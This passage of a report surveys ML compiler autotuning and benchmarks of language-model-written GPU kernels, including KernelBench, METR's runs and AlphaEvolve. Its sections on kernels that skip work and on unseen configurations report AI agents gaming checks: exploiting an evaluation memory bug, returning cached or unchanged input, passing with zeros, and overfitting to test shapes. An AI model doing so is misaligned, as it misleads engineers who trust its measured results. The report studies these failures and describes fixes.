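XLA's engineers had also been optimizing the compiler for the same 150 models, sometimes using XTAT's own discoveries. One of these led to a fix that cut the response time of a production model by 18%. That gain doesn't appear in the 5% average because the fix was already part of the baseline, so a tuner's successes can make its later results look smaller. On heavily used programs outside the benchmark set, Phothilimthana and colleagues saw average speedups of about 15%, which suggests that the compiler team had already removed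 much of the waste from the benchmarks.

#### The tuner in production

Google's tile-size and flag tuners save about 2% of TPU time across its whole fleet, according to a talk abstract published by TGGS, an engineering graduate school in Bangkok. This system gain is the most useful figure for Google's total computing power, though the abstract doesn't explain how Google calculated it.

*CATWILD* (Cano, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes XTAT's successor, which Google had developed and run for five years. The system produces tuned settings for jobs that account for about 70% of TPU training time. The average speedups over XLA's defaults are 5% to 15% for whole programs and 10% to 25% for single kernels. If every job in that 70% used its tuned settings and gained the whole-program average, Google would save roughly 3% to 9% of its TPU training time. The real saving is probably lower, because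 many jobs never use their tuned settings and the whole-program speedups are predictions.

In this system, too, learned models mainly reduce the resources needed for testing. A search similar to a genetic algorithm chooses the compiler flags. Learned models estimate how long chips would spend communicating, so Google can use one chip to test settings for a job that needs a thousand. Cano and colleagues estimate that tuning saves 8 to 30 times the resources it uses.

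Tuning can also slightly change a program's output. A different tile size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. In one case, a single new tile size reduced a model's accuracy by 2%, and four such changes together reduced it by 20%. Users have opted out of tuning for jobs that make up about a fifth of training time, mostly because of concerns like this.

### MLGO and AlphaDev

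Google has also used machine learning in LLVM, an open-source compiler for languages such as C++. Developers compile their software many times a day and expect the same result every time, so LLVM can't spend hours timing alternatives. Google's MLGO system instead uses a small neural network, trained in advance, to choose among them immediately.

In *MLGO*, Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021) first applied this to inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Inlining can shrink a program if the compiler can then simplify the copy, or enlarge it if the program ends up with many copies. The network learned by trial and error on more than 28,000 pieces of a Google search application, with a reward for reducing their size. It made programs up to 7% smaller than LLVM's strongest existing setting for reducing code size. On the search application itself, the reduction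 was 3.7% to 5.9%, depending on the training method. The network still helped four months later, after the compiler and the software had changed, though somewhat less.

Smaller code is useful on a phone but doesn't necessarily run faster. The second use, register allocation, aims for speed. A processor has only a few registers, which are its fastest storage, so the compiler must decide which values to keep in them. Brevdo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MLGO Regalloc*, reported that a learned policy let selected Google datacenter applications handle 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second. Google's *MLGO* (2022) reports that the improvement lasted for months after deployment.

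*Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM*, a 2022 panel presentation by Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues, gives the same 1.5% as a best case, along with size savings of up to 20%. LLVM's *Machine Learning* documentation still lists learned versions of only these two decisions. The gains apply to ordinary software on CPUs, so their effect on AI computing is small.

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev changed the instructions themselves. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, treated writing a sorting routine as a game in which each move adds one processor instruction. The agent earns a reward for a routine that sorts correctly and quickly. LLVM's standard C++ library adopted the resulting routines.

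AlphaDev's largest gains were on very short lists. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, the library became up to 70% faster on short sequences but only about 1.7% faster on those with more than 250,000 elements. *AI Builds Better Sorting Algorithms* reports that the new code took 71% less time to sort five integers, 10% less for 16 and 1% less for 262,144. The library sorts a long list by repeatedly splitting it into smaller ones, and it uses AlphaDev's routines only on the smallest pieces. Those routines replace code that took up only a small fraction of the running time, the *p* in Amdahl's law, so they do little to speed up the whole sort.

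### FlashAttention and the limits of tuning

People developed one of the most important kernel improvements of this period. Language models rely on attention, which scores every token against every other token. A text of *L* tokens produces an *L*-by-*L* table of scores, so 10,000 tokens produce 100 million scores. The usual program writes this table to slow memory, then reads it back to turn each row into weights that add up to one (softmax). It writes the weights to slow memory too, then reads them back to calculate a weighted average.

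Fusing these steps is difficult because each weight depends on the total for its whole row, so the program seems to need the complete row before it can start averaging. Dao and colleagues avoided this in *FlashAttention* (2022) by computing softmax over blocks of scores that fit in fast memory, keeping a running total for each row. When a new block changes the total, the program rescales the average it has built up so far. The result is mathematically exact, and the big table never goes to slow memory.

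*Advancing Transformer Architecture in Long-Context Large Language Models* (2023) compares the memory traffic of ordinary attention and FlashAttention. Ordinary attention moves an amount of data proportional to *Ld* + *L*², where *L* is the number of tokens and *d* is the number of values that represent each token. FlashAttention moves an amount proportional to *L*²*d*²/*M*, where *M* is the number of values that fit in fast memory. If *d* is 64 and *M* is 50,000, *d*²/*M* is about 0.08, so for long texts FlashAttention moves roughly a twelfth as much data, ignoring constant factors.

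*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports typical speedups of two to three times over standard PyTorch attention. The best reported speedup was 7.6 times, for attention in GPT-2. Even the typical speedup is far above XTAT's average, but standard PyTorch attention was a weaker baseline than XLA.

Ansor addressed part of the same problem in 2020. One of its test cases combined a matrix multiplication with softmax, as attention does, and Ansor beat the available libraries on it. But its six rules only rearrange a computation by tiling it, fusing steps, storing intermediate results or splitting up sums, and none introduces the rescaling that FlashAttention needs. Users can add their own rules, but someone would have had to discover the rescaling first.

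After people wrote FlashAttention, tuners could search over its block sizes. Tuners that choose from a fixed set of transformations can't go beyond that set, but language models can rewrite the code itself, and Google's AlphaEvolve has since sped up a FlashAttention kernel. The tuners' limit is therefore little evidence of what a language model might discover.

### Tuning in 2026

Most AI programmers now get autotuning through PyTorch and related tools. The torch.compile command sends a model to TorchInductor, which fuses operations and can choose among several versions of a kernel. Triton is a language for writing GPU kernels whose compiler handles details such as memory allocation, but the programmer decides which tile sizes and other settings the autotuner tries. With Helion, the programmer describes the computation in terms of tiles, and the software generates and times many Triton versions.

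Most compiler autotuning is plain search. Triton's autotuner times the configurations on the programmer's list, and TorchInductor's most thorough mode, max-autotune, also mainly times candidates. Helion has many more options to search, so predictions are more useful there, and recent versions can use a small learned model to choose what to time next. Researchers are still improving the learned approach. *Toward Compiler World Models* (2026), for example, reports a substantial reduction in the resources needed for tuning with TVM.

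Red Hat's *From hand-tuned to generated* (2026) compared these tools with hand-written Triton and with kernels from two AI products, KernelLLM and Makora Generate. The test covered three operations on two consumer GPUs and two datacenter GPUs from different vendors:

- In matrix multiplication, TorchInductor and Helion consistently matched or beat the hand-written kernels. The AI-written ones were generally 20% to 50% slower than the autotuned ones.
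- In layer normalization, which rescales a model's intermediate values, Helion was about 60% faster than hand-written Triton on one datacenter GPU. On the other, Makora's kernel was 2.6 times as fast as the rest.
- In a matrix multiplication fused with GELU, a function that models apply to each result, TorchInductor and Helion led on one datacenter GPU and KernelLLM on the other. On one consumer GPU, Helion reached only 27 trillion operations per second, while the others exceeded 150 trillion.

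No tool was best in every case, and Red Hat recommends starting with TorchInductor because it was consistently fast and needed little work. Helion often had the best results but could take more than 15 minutes to tune one kernel for one matrix size, and several hours for the full set of tests. All but two of the 852 test configurations gave correct results.

The hand-written baseline was weak. Red Hat deliberately used slightly modified kernels from Triton's tutorials, because most engineers start from something similar. Beating them doesn't show that a tool can match an expert who has spent weeks on one GPU. The AI-written kernels were also at a disadvantage, because they didn't get a full tuning loop. With the same few hours that Helion had to try different tile sizes, some of them would probably have closed much of the gap in matrix multiplication. The test, from February 2026, also didn't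 include attention, where a better algorithm had made such a large difference.

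## Benchmarks of GPU kernels written by language models

Most of what outsiders know about how well language models write GPU kernels comes from KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks released in February 2025, and from tests built on it or designed to correct it. One GPT-5.5 kernel ran 374 times as fast as PyTorch by skipping required computation, but the model's kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Much of the other disagreement between tests' results comes from their choice of baseline.

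### KernelBench and its score

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can rewrite PyTorch code to run faster and give the same output. It has three main levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which a good kernel could fuse. Level 3 has 50 complete models, such as the image classifier AlexNet. The language model chooses which operations to rewrite and which programming language to use. The benchmark then compares the outputs of the original and rewritten code on five sets of random inputs and times both versions.

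The benchmark's score, fast_p, is the share of all tasks for which the new kernel is correct and more than *p* times as fast as the baseline:

fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel and speedup > *p*) / (all tasks)

The speedup is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's. Here are five invented kernels:

| Kernel | Correct | PyTorch time | Kernel time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 10 ms | 4 ms | 2.5 |
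| B | Yes | 10 ms | 8 ms | 1.25 |
| C | Yes | 6 ms | 12 ms | 0.5 |
| D | No | 9 ms | 0.3 ms | 30 |
| E | Yes | 4 ms | 2 ms | 2.0 |

Kernels A, B and E are correct and faster than PyTorch, so fast_1 is 3/5, or 60%. Only A is correct and more than twice as fast, so fast_2 is 1/5, or 20%. E is exactly twice as fast, which is not enough to count towards fast_2. D counts towards neither score, despite its enormous speedup, because its output is wrong.

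Later studies often report an average speedup as well, usually the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* speedups). The average depends on how slow and incorrect kernels are counted. Over the four correct kernels in the table, it is 1.33. But an engineer would keep the PyTorch version wherever the new kernel is slower or wrong. Giving C and D a speedup of 1 for this reason makes the average over all five kernels 1.44. An average calculated this way can never fall below 1.

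When the benchmark launched, DeepSeek R1 did best with one attempt per task, beating PyTorch on 49 of the 250 tasks (just under 20%). OpenAI's o1 did so on 40 and GPT-4o on nine. Most failures were broken code. More than half of the kernels from most models crashed or gave the wrong output, as did over 70% of those from models without step-by-step reasoning.

In 2025, Ouyang and colleagues raised DeepSeek V3's fast_1 on level 2 from 4% to 37% by taking the best of 100 attempts instead of using a single one. However, the model failed to write a correct kernel for any of 34 convolution tasks in any attempt.

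### What METR got from the same models

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, suspected that KernelBench's launch scores were low partly because nobody had tried hard to raise them. The benchmark's developers had spent less than a dollar per problem. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reports METR's results from spending more.

METR first removed 45 of the 250 tasks. In some of them, the right answer didn't depend on the input. For example, softmax weights always add up to one, so their mean depends only on how many there are, and a kernel can return that constant without calculating anything. In others, every correct output was within 0.01 of zero, which was the error the test allowed. METR then added 14 harder tasks taken from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.

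METR's agent worked on eight attempts at a time. Whenever one finished, the agent started another from an earlier solution, chosen partly for its speed. Most models got 300 attempts per task, while o1, which cost about eight times as much, got 40. METR spent up to $35 per agent on a problem.

With this help, the best kernels from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had an average speedup of 1.81×, compared with 1.05× for the original KernelBench kernels. The newer o3-mini reached 1.81× by itself, and the best kernels from all the models together averaged 2.01×. Speedups were still rising after 200 to 300 attempts. The scores at KernelBench's launch therefore reflected the limited setup more than the limits of the models.

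METR's average follows the second convention, using the original code wherever every attempt was slower. This suits METR's practical question of whether the agent is worth paying for. METR estimated that optimizing a program with o3-mini pays for itself after about 27 hours of running time on an H100 GPU. A human kernel engineer often costs thousands of dollars per kernel, so small projects previously had to do without one.

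The result is much weaker evidence about large AI companies, because the tasks start from simple PyTorch code, while a leading lab starts from code that specialists have already tuned. METR estimated that labs spend around five engineer-years optimizing inference for each model architecture. METR's agents could not adapt FlashAttention 2, a human-designed attention kernel, to new constraints. Those agents ran on models from early 2025, so the failure is probably out of date, but the objection about the starting code applies to current models too.

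### Kernels that skip the work

Also in February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that it said could make common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. Users who reran the published kernels soon found that some of the largest speedups were false, and that one kernel reported as much faster than PyTorch was actually slower. Sakana acknowledged that its agent had exploited a memory bug in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. It tightened the test and began revising the paper.

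METR removed one of its own kernels, which was suspiciously fast and seems to have used a similar trick. The kernel allocated a new block of memory for its output. It apparently got the block where the reference program had just written the correct answer, and returned that answer.

Sakana later developed a more demanding benchmark, robust-kbench. According to the AI company Turing, the measured speedup fell from 3.13× to 1.49× after Sakana dealt with contaminated tasks. So a good part of the gain had come from those tasks, though a 1.49× speedup would still be useful.

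Better evaluation code can't fix a definition of "correct" that is too loose. KernelBench accepts an output if each number is close enough to the right one, but the allowed error doesn't shrink for tasks whose correct answers are tiny. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that an output of all zeros passes four of the first 60 tasks at 16-bit precision.

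One of the four is a softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers. Each output row must add up to one, so the average number is about 0.0000025, far below the permitted error of 0.01. One kernel cut every row into 384 chunks and applied softmax to each chunk separately, so its rows added up to 384. It passed, and for two days the researchers considered it their best result. Another kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored 283×. The researchers now check the error relative to the size of the correct answer, whether the kernel filled its output, and whether softmax rows add up to one.

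The 374× kernel exploited the test inputs instead. KernelBench draws these at random from between 0 and 1. The operation being tested, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it leaves those inputs unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the shape of the test input and returned the input untouched. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) caught such shortcuts by also testing each kernel on inputs that were negated, three times larger, or a hundred times smaller.

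Some tasks were also too small to time well. On the ReLU task, PyTorch originally took 0.013 milliseconds, so the fixed overhead of starting a kernel could matter more than the kernel's quality. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarged the task so that it took about 7 milliseconds.

### Newer models against a stronger PyTorch

Recent Nvidia GPUs have special circuits for matrix multiplication, called Tensor Cores. One line of PyTorch code switches them on for 32-bit numbers, which slightly reduces precision. The original KernelBench left this setting off, so a model could appear to beat PyTorch just by calling Nvidia's own library with the setting on.

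Zhang and colleagues turned it on for the baseline and added their hidden tests. Seven models got five attempts at each task but could not run their code and revise it. The average speedup in the table covers every correct kernel, including the slow ones.

| Model | Correct | fast_1 | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 53.0% | 0.88× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 51.4% | 0.80× |
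| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 39.7% | 0.61× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 42.1% | 0.60× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 40.5% | 0.57× |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 42.9% | 0.48× |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 40.9% | 0.47× |

Under the original rules, GPT-5.5 had averaged 1.43×. On level 2, which has many matrix multiplications, the stronger baseline alone reduced its average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests lowered it by only another 0.03. Shortcuts mattered more on level 1, where the hidden tests reduced the average from 1.37× to 1.17× and the stronger baseline reduced it further to 0.90×.

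GPT-5.5's 0.88× and METR's 1.81× were measured differently, so the difference isn't evidence that models have got worse. METR's agents could test their code hundreds of times, and METR replaced their failures with the original program. An engineer using GPT-5.5 could likewise keep PyTorch for the 47% of tasks where the model didn't beat it, and would get a speedup overall.

Numerical precision also affects the speedup. Companies mostly run AI models at 16 bits or fewer, where PyTorch uses Tensor Cores anyway. In a separate test at 16 bits, GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63× speedup on level 2, mainly because it fused operations that PyTorch runs one after another. But the baseline was PyTorch's default mode, so someone who already uses torch.compile would gain less.

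Agarwal and colleagues counted a kernel as faster only if it beat every PyTorch option in their comparison, including torch.compile. They tested GPT-5.6 on 56 single operations at 16-bit precision on an A100 GPU. It wrote 51 correct kernels, and 22 of them were faster, with a median speedup of 1.235× and a maximum of 3.06×. One of the faster kernels multiplied triangular matrices and skipped the half of the result that is always zero, which PyTorch calculates and then discards.

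That is a large improvement since the launch of KernelBench, when the best model beat a weaker baseline on 12% of single operations. The best open-weight model in the same test, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, got 30% of its kernels right, but it dates from 2024, so the gap is weak evidence about current open models. Scores can also depend on the programming language. A smaller Qwen model got 10.7% of its kernels right in Triton but none in CUDA, Nvidia's own language, mostly because in CUDA it failed on the surrounding setup code before reaching the kernel.

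None of these comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra or anything newer. The current models would probably score higher, particularly with a testing loop.

### Quantization and communication between GPUs

KernelBench covers few of the tasks that companies now pay kernel engineers to do. It leaves out quantization, for example, which stores numbers in eight or even four bits, together with scale factors for converting them back. Quantization saves memory and can speed up a model considerably, but the kernel has to handle scales and rounding throughout.

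*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested five ways of generating Triton kernels on 176 tasks, including six on quantization. All 30 attempts at quantization failed, although many of the kernels compiled. The two agents used DeepSeek-V3.2, and the other three methods got only one pass at each task. These failures are therefore weak evidence about what GPT-5.6 or a later model could do with a compiler and a few hours.

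The failures show what makes some kernels hard to get right. In one task outside the quantization group, the kernel had to take the exponential of many numbers and then average the results. GPUs process numbers in fixed-size blocks, so the last block may have empty places, and the generated kernel filled these with zeros. Zeros don't change an ordinary sum, but the exponential of zero is one, so every empty place added one to the total. This made the answer wrong even though each line of the kernel was reasonable by itself.

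Of all the correct kernels in the study, 46.6% were slower than PyTorch's default mode. The proportion varied from 18% on the A100 to 76% on the L20, another Nvidia GPU. Beating PyTorch on one chip is therefore only modest evidence that a kernel will beat it on another.

One agent, GEAK, had three rounds to improve its kernels. The share that were correct rose from 18% to 31%, while the average speedup of the correct kernels fell from 1.58× to 1.44×. Much of the fall happened because the newly repaired kernels were slow and brought the average down. METR's result appears to show the opposite trend, but METR kept the fastest attempt for each task, so extra attempts could not lower its figure. GEAK's edits were also mostly repairs. An agent can more easily tell what to change from a compiler error, which points to a particular mistake, than from a slow running time.

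Large models run on many GPUs, which spend part of their time exchanging data. Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026) has 87 problems involving these exchanges, taken from codebases such as DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM. Each problem starts from PyTorch code that uses NCCL, Nvidia's communication library. The language model has to write a kernel that moves data directly between GPUs, which also lets them calculate while data is still arriving.

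GPT-5.5 solved the most problems, writing correct kernels for 28 (32%) with one attempt at each and 36 with three. Gemini 3 Pro went from 24 to 35 when it could compile, test and revise its code, but it stopped improving after about 20 steps. Feedback helped fix syntax errors and simple bugs. Most of the remaining failures were in coordinating the GPUs, such as which GPU holds which part of the data and in what order they exchange it.

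Of the 28 kernels GPT-5.5 got right, 22 were faster than the baseline. In the stricter version of KernelBench, nearly all of its solutions were correct, but only about half were faster. The difference makes sense because the single-GPU baseline uses Nvidia's best matrix routines, while Together AI found that its multi-GPU baselines ran far below the hardware's limits.

Measuring kernels against the hardware's theoretical limits avoids having to choose a baseline. One generated kernel multiplied matrices and collected the results from all the GPUs in 87.9 microseconds, a 3.6× speedup over PyTorch and NCCL, which took 320.6. The theoretical minimum was 4.99 microseconds, so the new kernel reached less than 6% of the hardware's peak. Real programs may be unable to get close to that minimum, but the comparison shows how much room for improvement the baseline left.

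Some of the successful kernels were for operations that had no publicly available optimized version. For example, Gemini 3 Pro wrote one for a step in NVIDIA NeMo-RL, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning. Language models may be most useful for operations like this, which no specialist has yet taken the time to optimize.

### Wins that disappear on unseen configurations

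A kernel can be correct and faster in every case its developers test, yet slow down or fail in others. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, measured how often this happens. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote kernels for the GPU in an Apple M1 Pro chip, covering 10 tasks from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. In each round, the model saw the current best kernel and its detailed results, then proposed a new version. The program kept the new version only if it scored higher on a known set of configurations. Gallego then ran the final kernel on a configuration not used in the search, such as a larger grid or a different arithmetic setting.

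The models wrote 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the one supplied with the task. For 16 of them (30%), the gain did not carry over to the unseen configuration. Ten of the 16 were slower there than the original, some by only a few percent. Two gave wrong answers, and four ran at about the original speed.

The clearest case is a step in a cryptographic proof, where the setting *d* was 2 in every configuration in the search. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for *d* = 2 that made its kernel 8.14 times as fast as the original, but with *d* = 3 the kernel was 10% slower than the original. GPT-5.5 did something similar with a three-dimensional Fourier transform. Its kernel was 2.95 times as fast on the known sizes but ran at 0.23 times the original speed on a larger cube. *Metal-Sci* (2026), the paper that introduced the scientific tasks, points out that an engineer who saw only the result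 on the known sizes would adopt the kernel as a threefold improvement.

Reading the code would not always reveal the problem. In another cryptographic task, Opus 4.7 rewrote a subroutine to use small lookup tables, and the code contains no condition that singles out the test. The known configuration used the subroutine three times per thread, and the kernel became 2.1 times as fast. The unseen configuration used it 15 times per thread, which exhausted the chip's fastest storage and made the kernel about three times slower than the original.

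The task descriptions required kernels that worked for general settings, and nobody had asked the models to game the benchmark. Gallego argues that selection is enough to explain the result, since the search rewarded only speed on the known configurations. After examining all 16 cases, he classified 14 as specialised or overfitted in some way. The other two were real improvements, but they showed no speedup on the unseen configuration because the original kernel already ran at the hardware's limit there.

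The 30% may also be slightly too low. Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the hidden configuration, and four winning kernels contained a branch written for it. He reran those tasks with the information removed. On the hidden configuration, GPT-5.5's kernel for one of them fell from 2.31 times the original's speed to 0.68 times.

Specialisation can still be useful. An AI company may run the same model with the same matrix sizes for months, so a kernel that is fast only for those sizes would meet its needs. Autotuners specialise in the same way, and Zhang and colleagues treat fixed input shapes as a legitimate optimisation. The two kernels that gave wrong answers are much more worrying than the ones that lost a few percent. It is unclear whether the 30% would hold for AI workloads on datacenter GPUs, because these tasks were chosen from fields where models have seen few examples for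 Apple's chips.

### Training-speed tests in Anthropic's system cards

One of the pre-release tests that Anthropic describes in its system cards measures how much a new model can speed up the training of a smaller AI model. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 achieved a speedup of 69.61×, according to Data Science Dojo, a company that teaches data science.

This speedup is much larger than any in the verified kernel tests, and the slow starting program probably explains most of the difference. A program can become 69.61 times as fast only if nearly 99% of its original running time was avoidable. No lab would tolerate that much waste in its main training run. The test is still useful for comparing models, since they all start from the same code, but it can't be used to estimate how much faster Anthropic could train its next model.

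Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also covers broader measures of how much the models accelerate research. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was still well below its human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the pace of internal research was in line with current trends. Anthropic would be unlikely to describe the effect that way if it could make its own training runs dozens of times faster.

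### How much of a model's running time the kernels can reach

Even when a generated kernel is correct, general and faster than the best alternative, its value depends on the operation's share of the total running time, *p* in Amdahl's law. KernelBench doesn't measure this share, but Agarwal and colleagues measured it for several complete models. They sorted each model's kernels by type and counted matrix multiplications, convolutions and FlashAttention as already optimized. They called normalization, softmax, table lookups and similar operations "addressable", meaning that a language model had a realistic chance of improving them.

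The table gives the results for language models and for DLRM, a recommendation model of the kind that chooses advertisements or videos.

| Workload | Already optimized | Addressable | Estimated time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter language model, inference | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, inference | 79.8% | 16.8% | 2.5% |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 2.4% |
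| DLRM, inference | 37.4% | 58.2% | 8.6% |
| DLRM, training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 6.2% |

Each estimate is the product of the addressable share, the fraction of kernels that a language model improved, and the fraction of running time saved on those kernels. For DLRM, the researchers wrote 12 new benchmark tasks. Five of the generated kernels beat the baseline, with a median speedup of 1.552×, so the estimated saving for inference is 0.582 × 5/12 × (1 − 1/1.552), or 8.6%.

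The published estimates for language models use the same success rate and speedup, even though those figures come from recommendation kernels. GPT-5.6's results on KernelBench, where it improved 22 of 56 kernels with a median speedup of 1.235×, seem more appropriate. With those results, the estimated savings fall to about 0.7% for the larger model. For the smaller model, they fall to 1.3% for inference and 1.2% for training.

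Larger language models have less to gain because their matrix multiplications take up more of the time. The optimizer step, which updates the model's parameters, takes another 18% of training time. It moves about 88 gigabytes through memory for the 14-billion-parameter model and already runs about as fast as the memory allows. Recommendation models have more to gain because a single kernel can combine their many table lookups. The best of the new kernels merged eight lookups and was 6.9 times as fast as the baseline.

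Total savings could be larger than these estimates, which leave out the time GPUs spend communicating. Together AI says this can exceed 20% of the time it takes to serve a request. Halving a share that large would save more than any estimate in the table, unless the GPUs were already doing other useful work during that time.

The estimates also assume that language models can't improve the matrix and attention kernels. That is reasonable for a model with only a few attempts, because Nvidia's engineers have worked on those kernels for years. A long search by a stronger model might improve them, and AlphaEvolve has already sped up kernels of this type for Google's own models. If matrix multiplication takes 80% of the running time, making it just 5% faster saves 3.8% of the total, which is more than any of the table's estimates for language models.

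## AlphaEvolve and other AI-written kernels in production

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve agent had sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. Meta has since put kernels from a similar system into production, and OpenAI has AI-written kernels for its Jalapeño chip. Google and Meta also report gains for whole jobs, which benchmarks can't measure. These gains range from 1% less training time to more than 60% higher throughput.

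### How AlphaEvolve searches

An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a working program and a scoring function. Comments in the program mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and the scoring function runs any version of the program and returns one or more numbers. The first version can be very crude. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the cycle that follows:

1. The system picks a parent program from a database of earlier versions, along with a few others as inspiration.
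2. It writes a prompt containing these programs, their scores and any background the engineer has supplied, such as a research paper.
3. A language model proposes an edit, giving the exact lines to replace and the new ones.
4. The system applies the edit and scores the new program.
5. If the result is promising, the program joins the database and can become a parent itself.

A system that always chose the best program as the parent could get stuck making small changes to one idea. AlphaEvolve's database uses two older techniques to keep some variety. One groups programs by a trait such as length and keeps the best in each group. The other evolves several populations separately and occasionally moves programs between them.

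The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to make many quick suggestions and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to make fewer but better ones. Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. The results got worse when the model always started from the original program, when the prompt left out background material, and when a single small model did all the work. They ran these tests on mathematical problems, so it is less certain how much each part contributed to the kernels.

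FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, needed millions of suggestions and did not benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and its results improve as the underlying model improves. With Gemini 4 it could probably do better than in 2025, though no model can greatly speed up a kernel that already runs close to the hardware's limit.

### Why it needs a cheap and reliable score

AlphaEvolve has to score each of the thousands of programs it suggests. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per program feasible, but at that rate 1,000 programs take 100,000 hours. Scoring each one with a full Gemini training run would take far too much computing, so Google timed a single kernel instead. AlphaEvolve can also save computing by trying each program on small, easy tests first and continuing only if it does well.

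The score also has to be reliable, because the search keeps whatever raises it. If the scoring function has a loophole, the search will select a program that exploits it and build later programs from that one. GPT-5.5's kernel that returned its input unchanged is the sort of program it would select. Google's engineers avoided much of this risk by choosing tasks where AlphaEvolve had little chance of producing a wrong answer, or where they had a good way to catch one.

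### From a 23% faster kernel to 1% less training time

The Gemini kernel multiplies matrices in tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. Engineers can run an autotuner, but it has to search again whenever a shape changes, which interrupts research. They can also write a rule that picks a tile size for any shape immediately, but a good rule takes a lot of expert work. AlphaEvolve evolved such a rule, scoring each candidate by the kernel's running time on real TPUs.

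Google collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users needed. AlphaEvolve optimized the rule on half of them, and the engineers tested it on the other half. This split guards against the kind of overfitting Gallego found, at least for shapes similar to those in use at the time.

The rule only decides how to divide up the work, so it can't make the multiplication mathematically wrong. It can still change the rounding, as Google's autotuners sometimes do.

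Novikov and colleagues report an "average 23% kernel speedup across all kernels" over the experts' rule, and a "corresponding" 1% reduction in Gemini's training time. They don't define "speedup". It usually means that the new kernel is 1.23 times as fast, and Shen and colleagues used that meaning to calculate that the old kernel took about 5% of training time. If it means instead that the new kernel takes 23% less time, the old kernel's share was 0.01 / 0.23, or about 4.3%.

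The usual meaning fits the wording better, but rounding affects the estimate more than the choice of definition does. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, a kernel that became 1.23 times as fast would have taken between 2.7% and 8% of training time. The 23% is also an average, so the most heavily used shapes may have gained more or less. On any of these assumptions, the kernel takes up a small part of training, and even eliminating its running time would save only about 5%.

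#### How good the experts' rule was

AlphaEvolve's 23% improvement is relative to a rule that experts had written, not to the best tile size for each shape, which an autotuner could have found. XLA's hand-tuned formula chose tile sizes that were on average only 6.1% slower than the best known, but the experts' Gemini rule must have been much further from the best, since AlphaEvolve improved on it by 23%.

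*CUDA-L2* (2025) shows that a speedup can shrink considerably when measured against a stronger baseline. The system uses language models and reinforcement learning to write matrix-multiplication kernels for Nvidia's A100. Across 1,000 configurations, its kernels were 22% faster than PyTorch's standard routine and 19.2% faster than Nvidia's cuBLAS library, but only 11.4% faster than Nvidia's library with autotuning.

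An evolved rule may choose tile sizes nearly as well as an exhaustive search. *Waypoint* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to evolve tiling rules for CPUs. On matrix shapes common in language models, the tilings these rules chose were at most 1.94% slower than the best from an exhaustive search, and the rules chose them 18,851 times faster. The tilings' running times are estimates from a performance model, so the gap might be larger on real chips. If the Gemini rule is similar, its main advantage over autotuning is that researchers get a nearly optimal tile size without waiting.

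AlphaEvolve also saved labour, though Google has given two different figures for how much. Novikov and colleagues report that days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says they replaced weeks. Neither source gives the time engineers spent setting up the search.

### Methods that need fewer multiplications

A tiling rule leaves the number of multiplications unchanged. AI has also found methods that need fewer, but the best-known result of 2026 makes no difference to real kernels, even for the largest matrices in use. In October, OpenAI proved that the number of operations need only grow roughly as the matrix size to the power 2.25, down from about 2.37, but the proof did not construct an algorithm. In November, it published a proof that no method can improve on this exponent. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication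 from Polynomial Packings*, worked out an explicit algorithm with the same exponent but calls it "galactic" because its fixed overhead is enormous. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, also expects no change in practical computing. Simpler methods can help. Strassen's method, from 1969, splits each matrix into four blocks and needs seven block multiplications instead of eight, but it adds memory traffic that can cancel the saving. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *FalconGEMM*, reduced that traffic and beat vendor libraries by about 8% to 18% on several GPUs and CPUs. Their software uses methods that existed before 2026, choosing among Strassen's method, newer ones from Google's AlphaTensor system and ordinary multiplication according to the matrix shape and the chip.

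### An attention kernel and a TPU circuit

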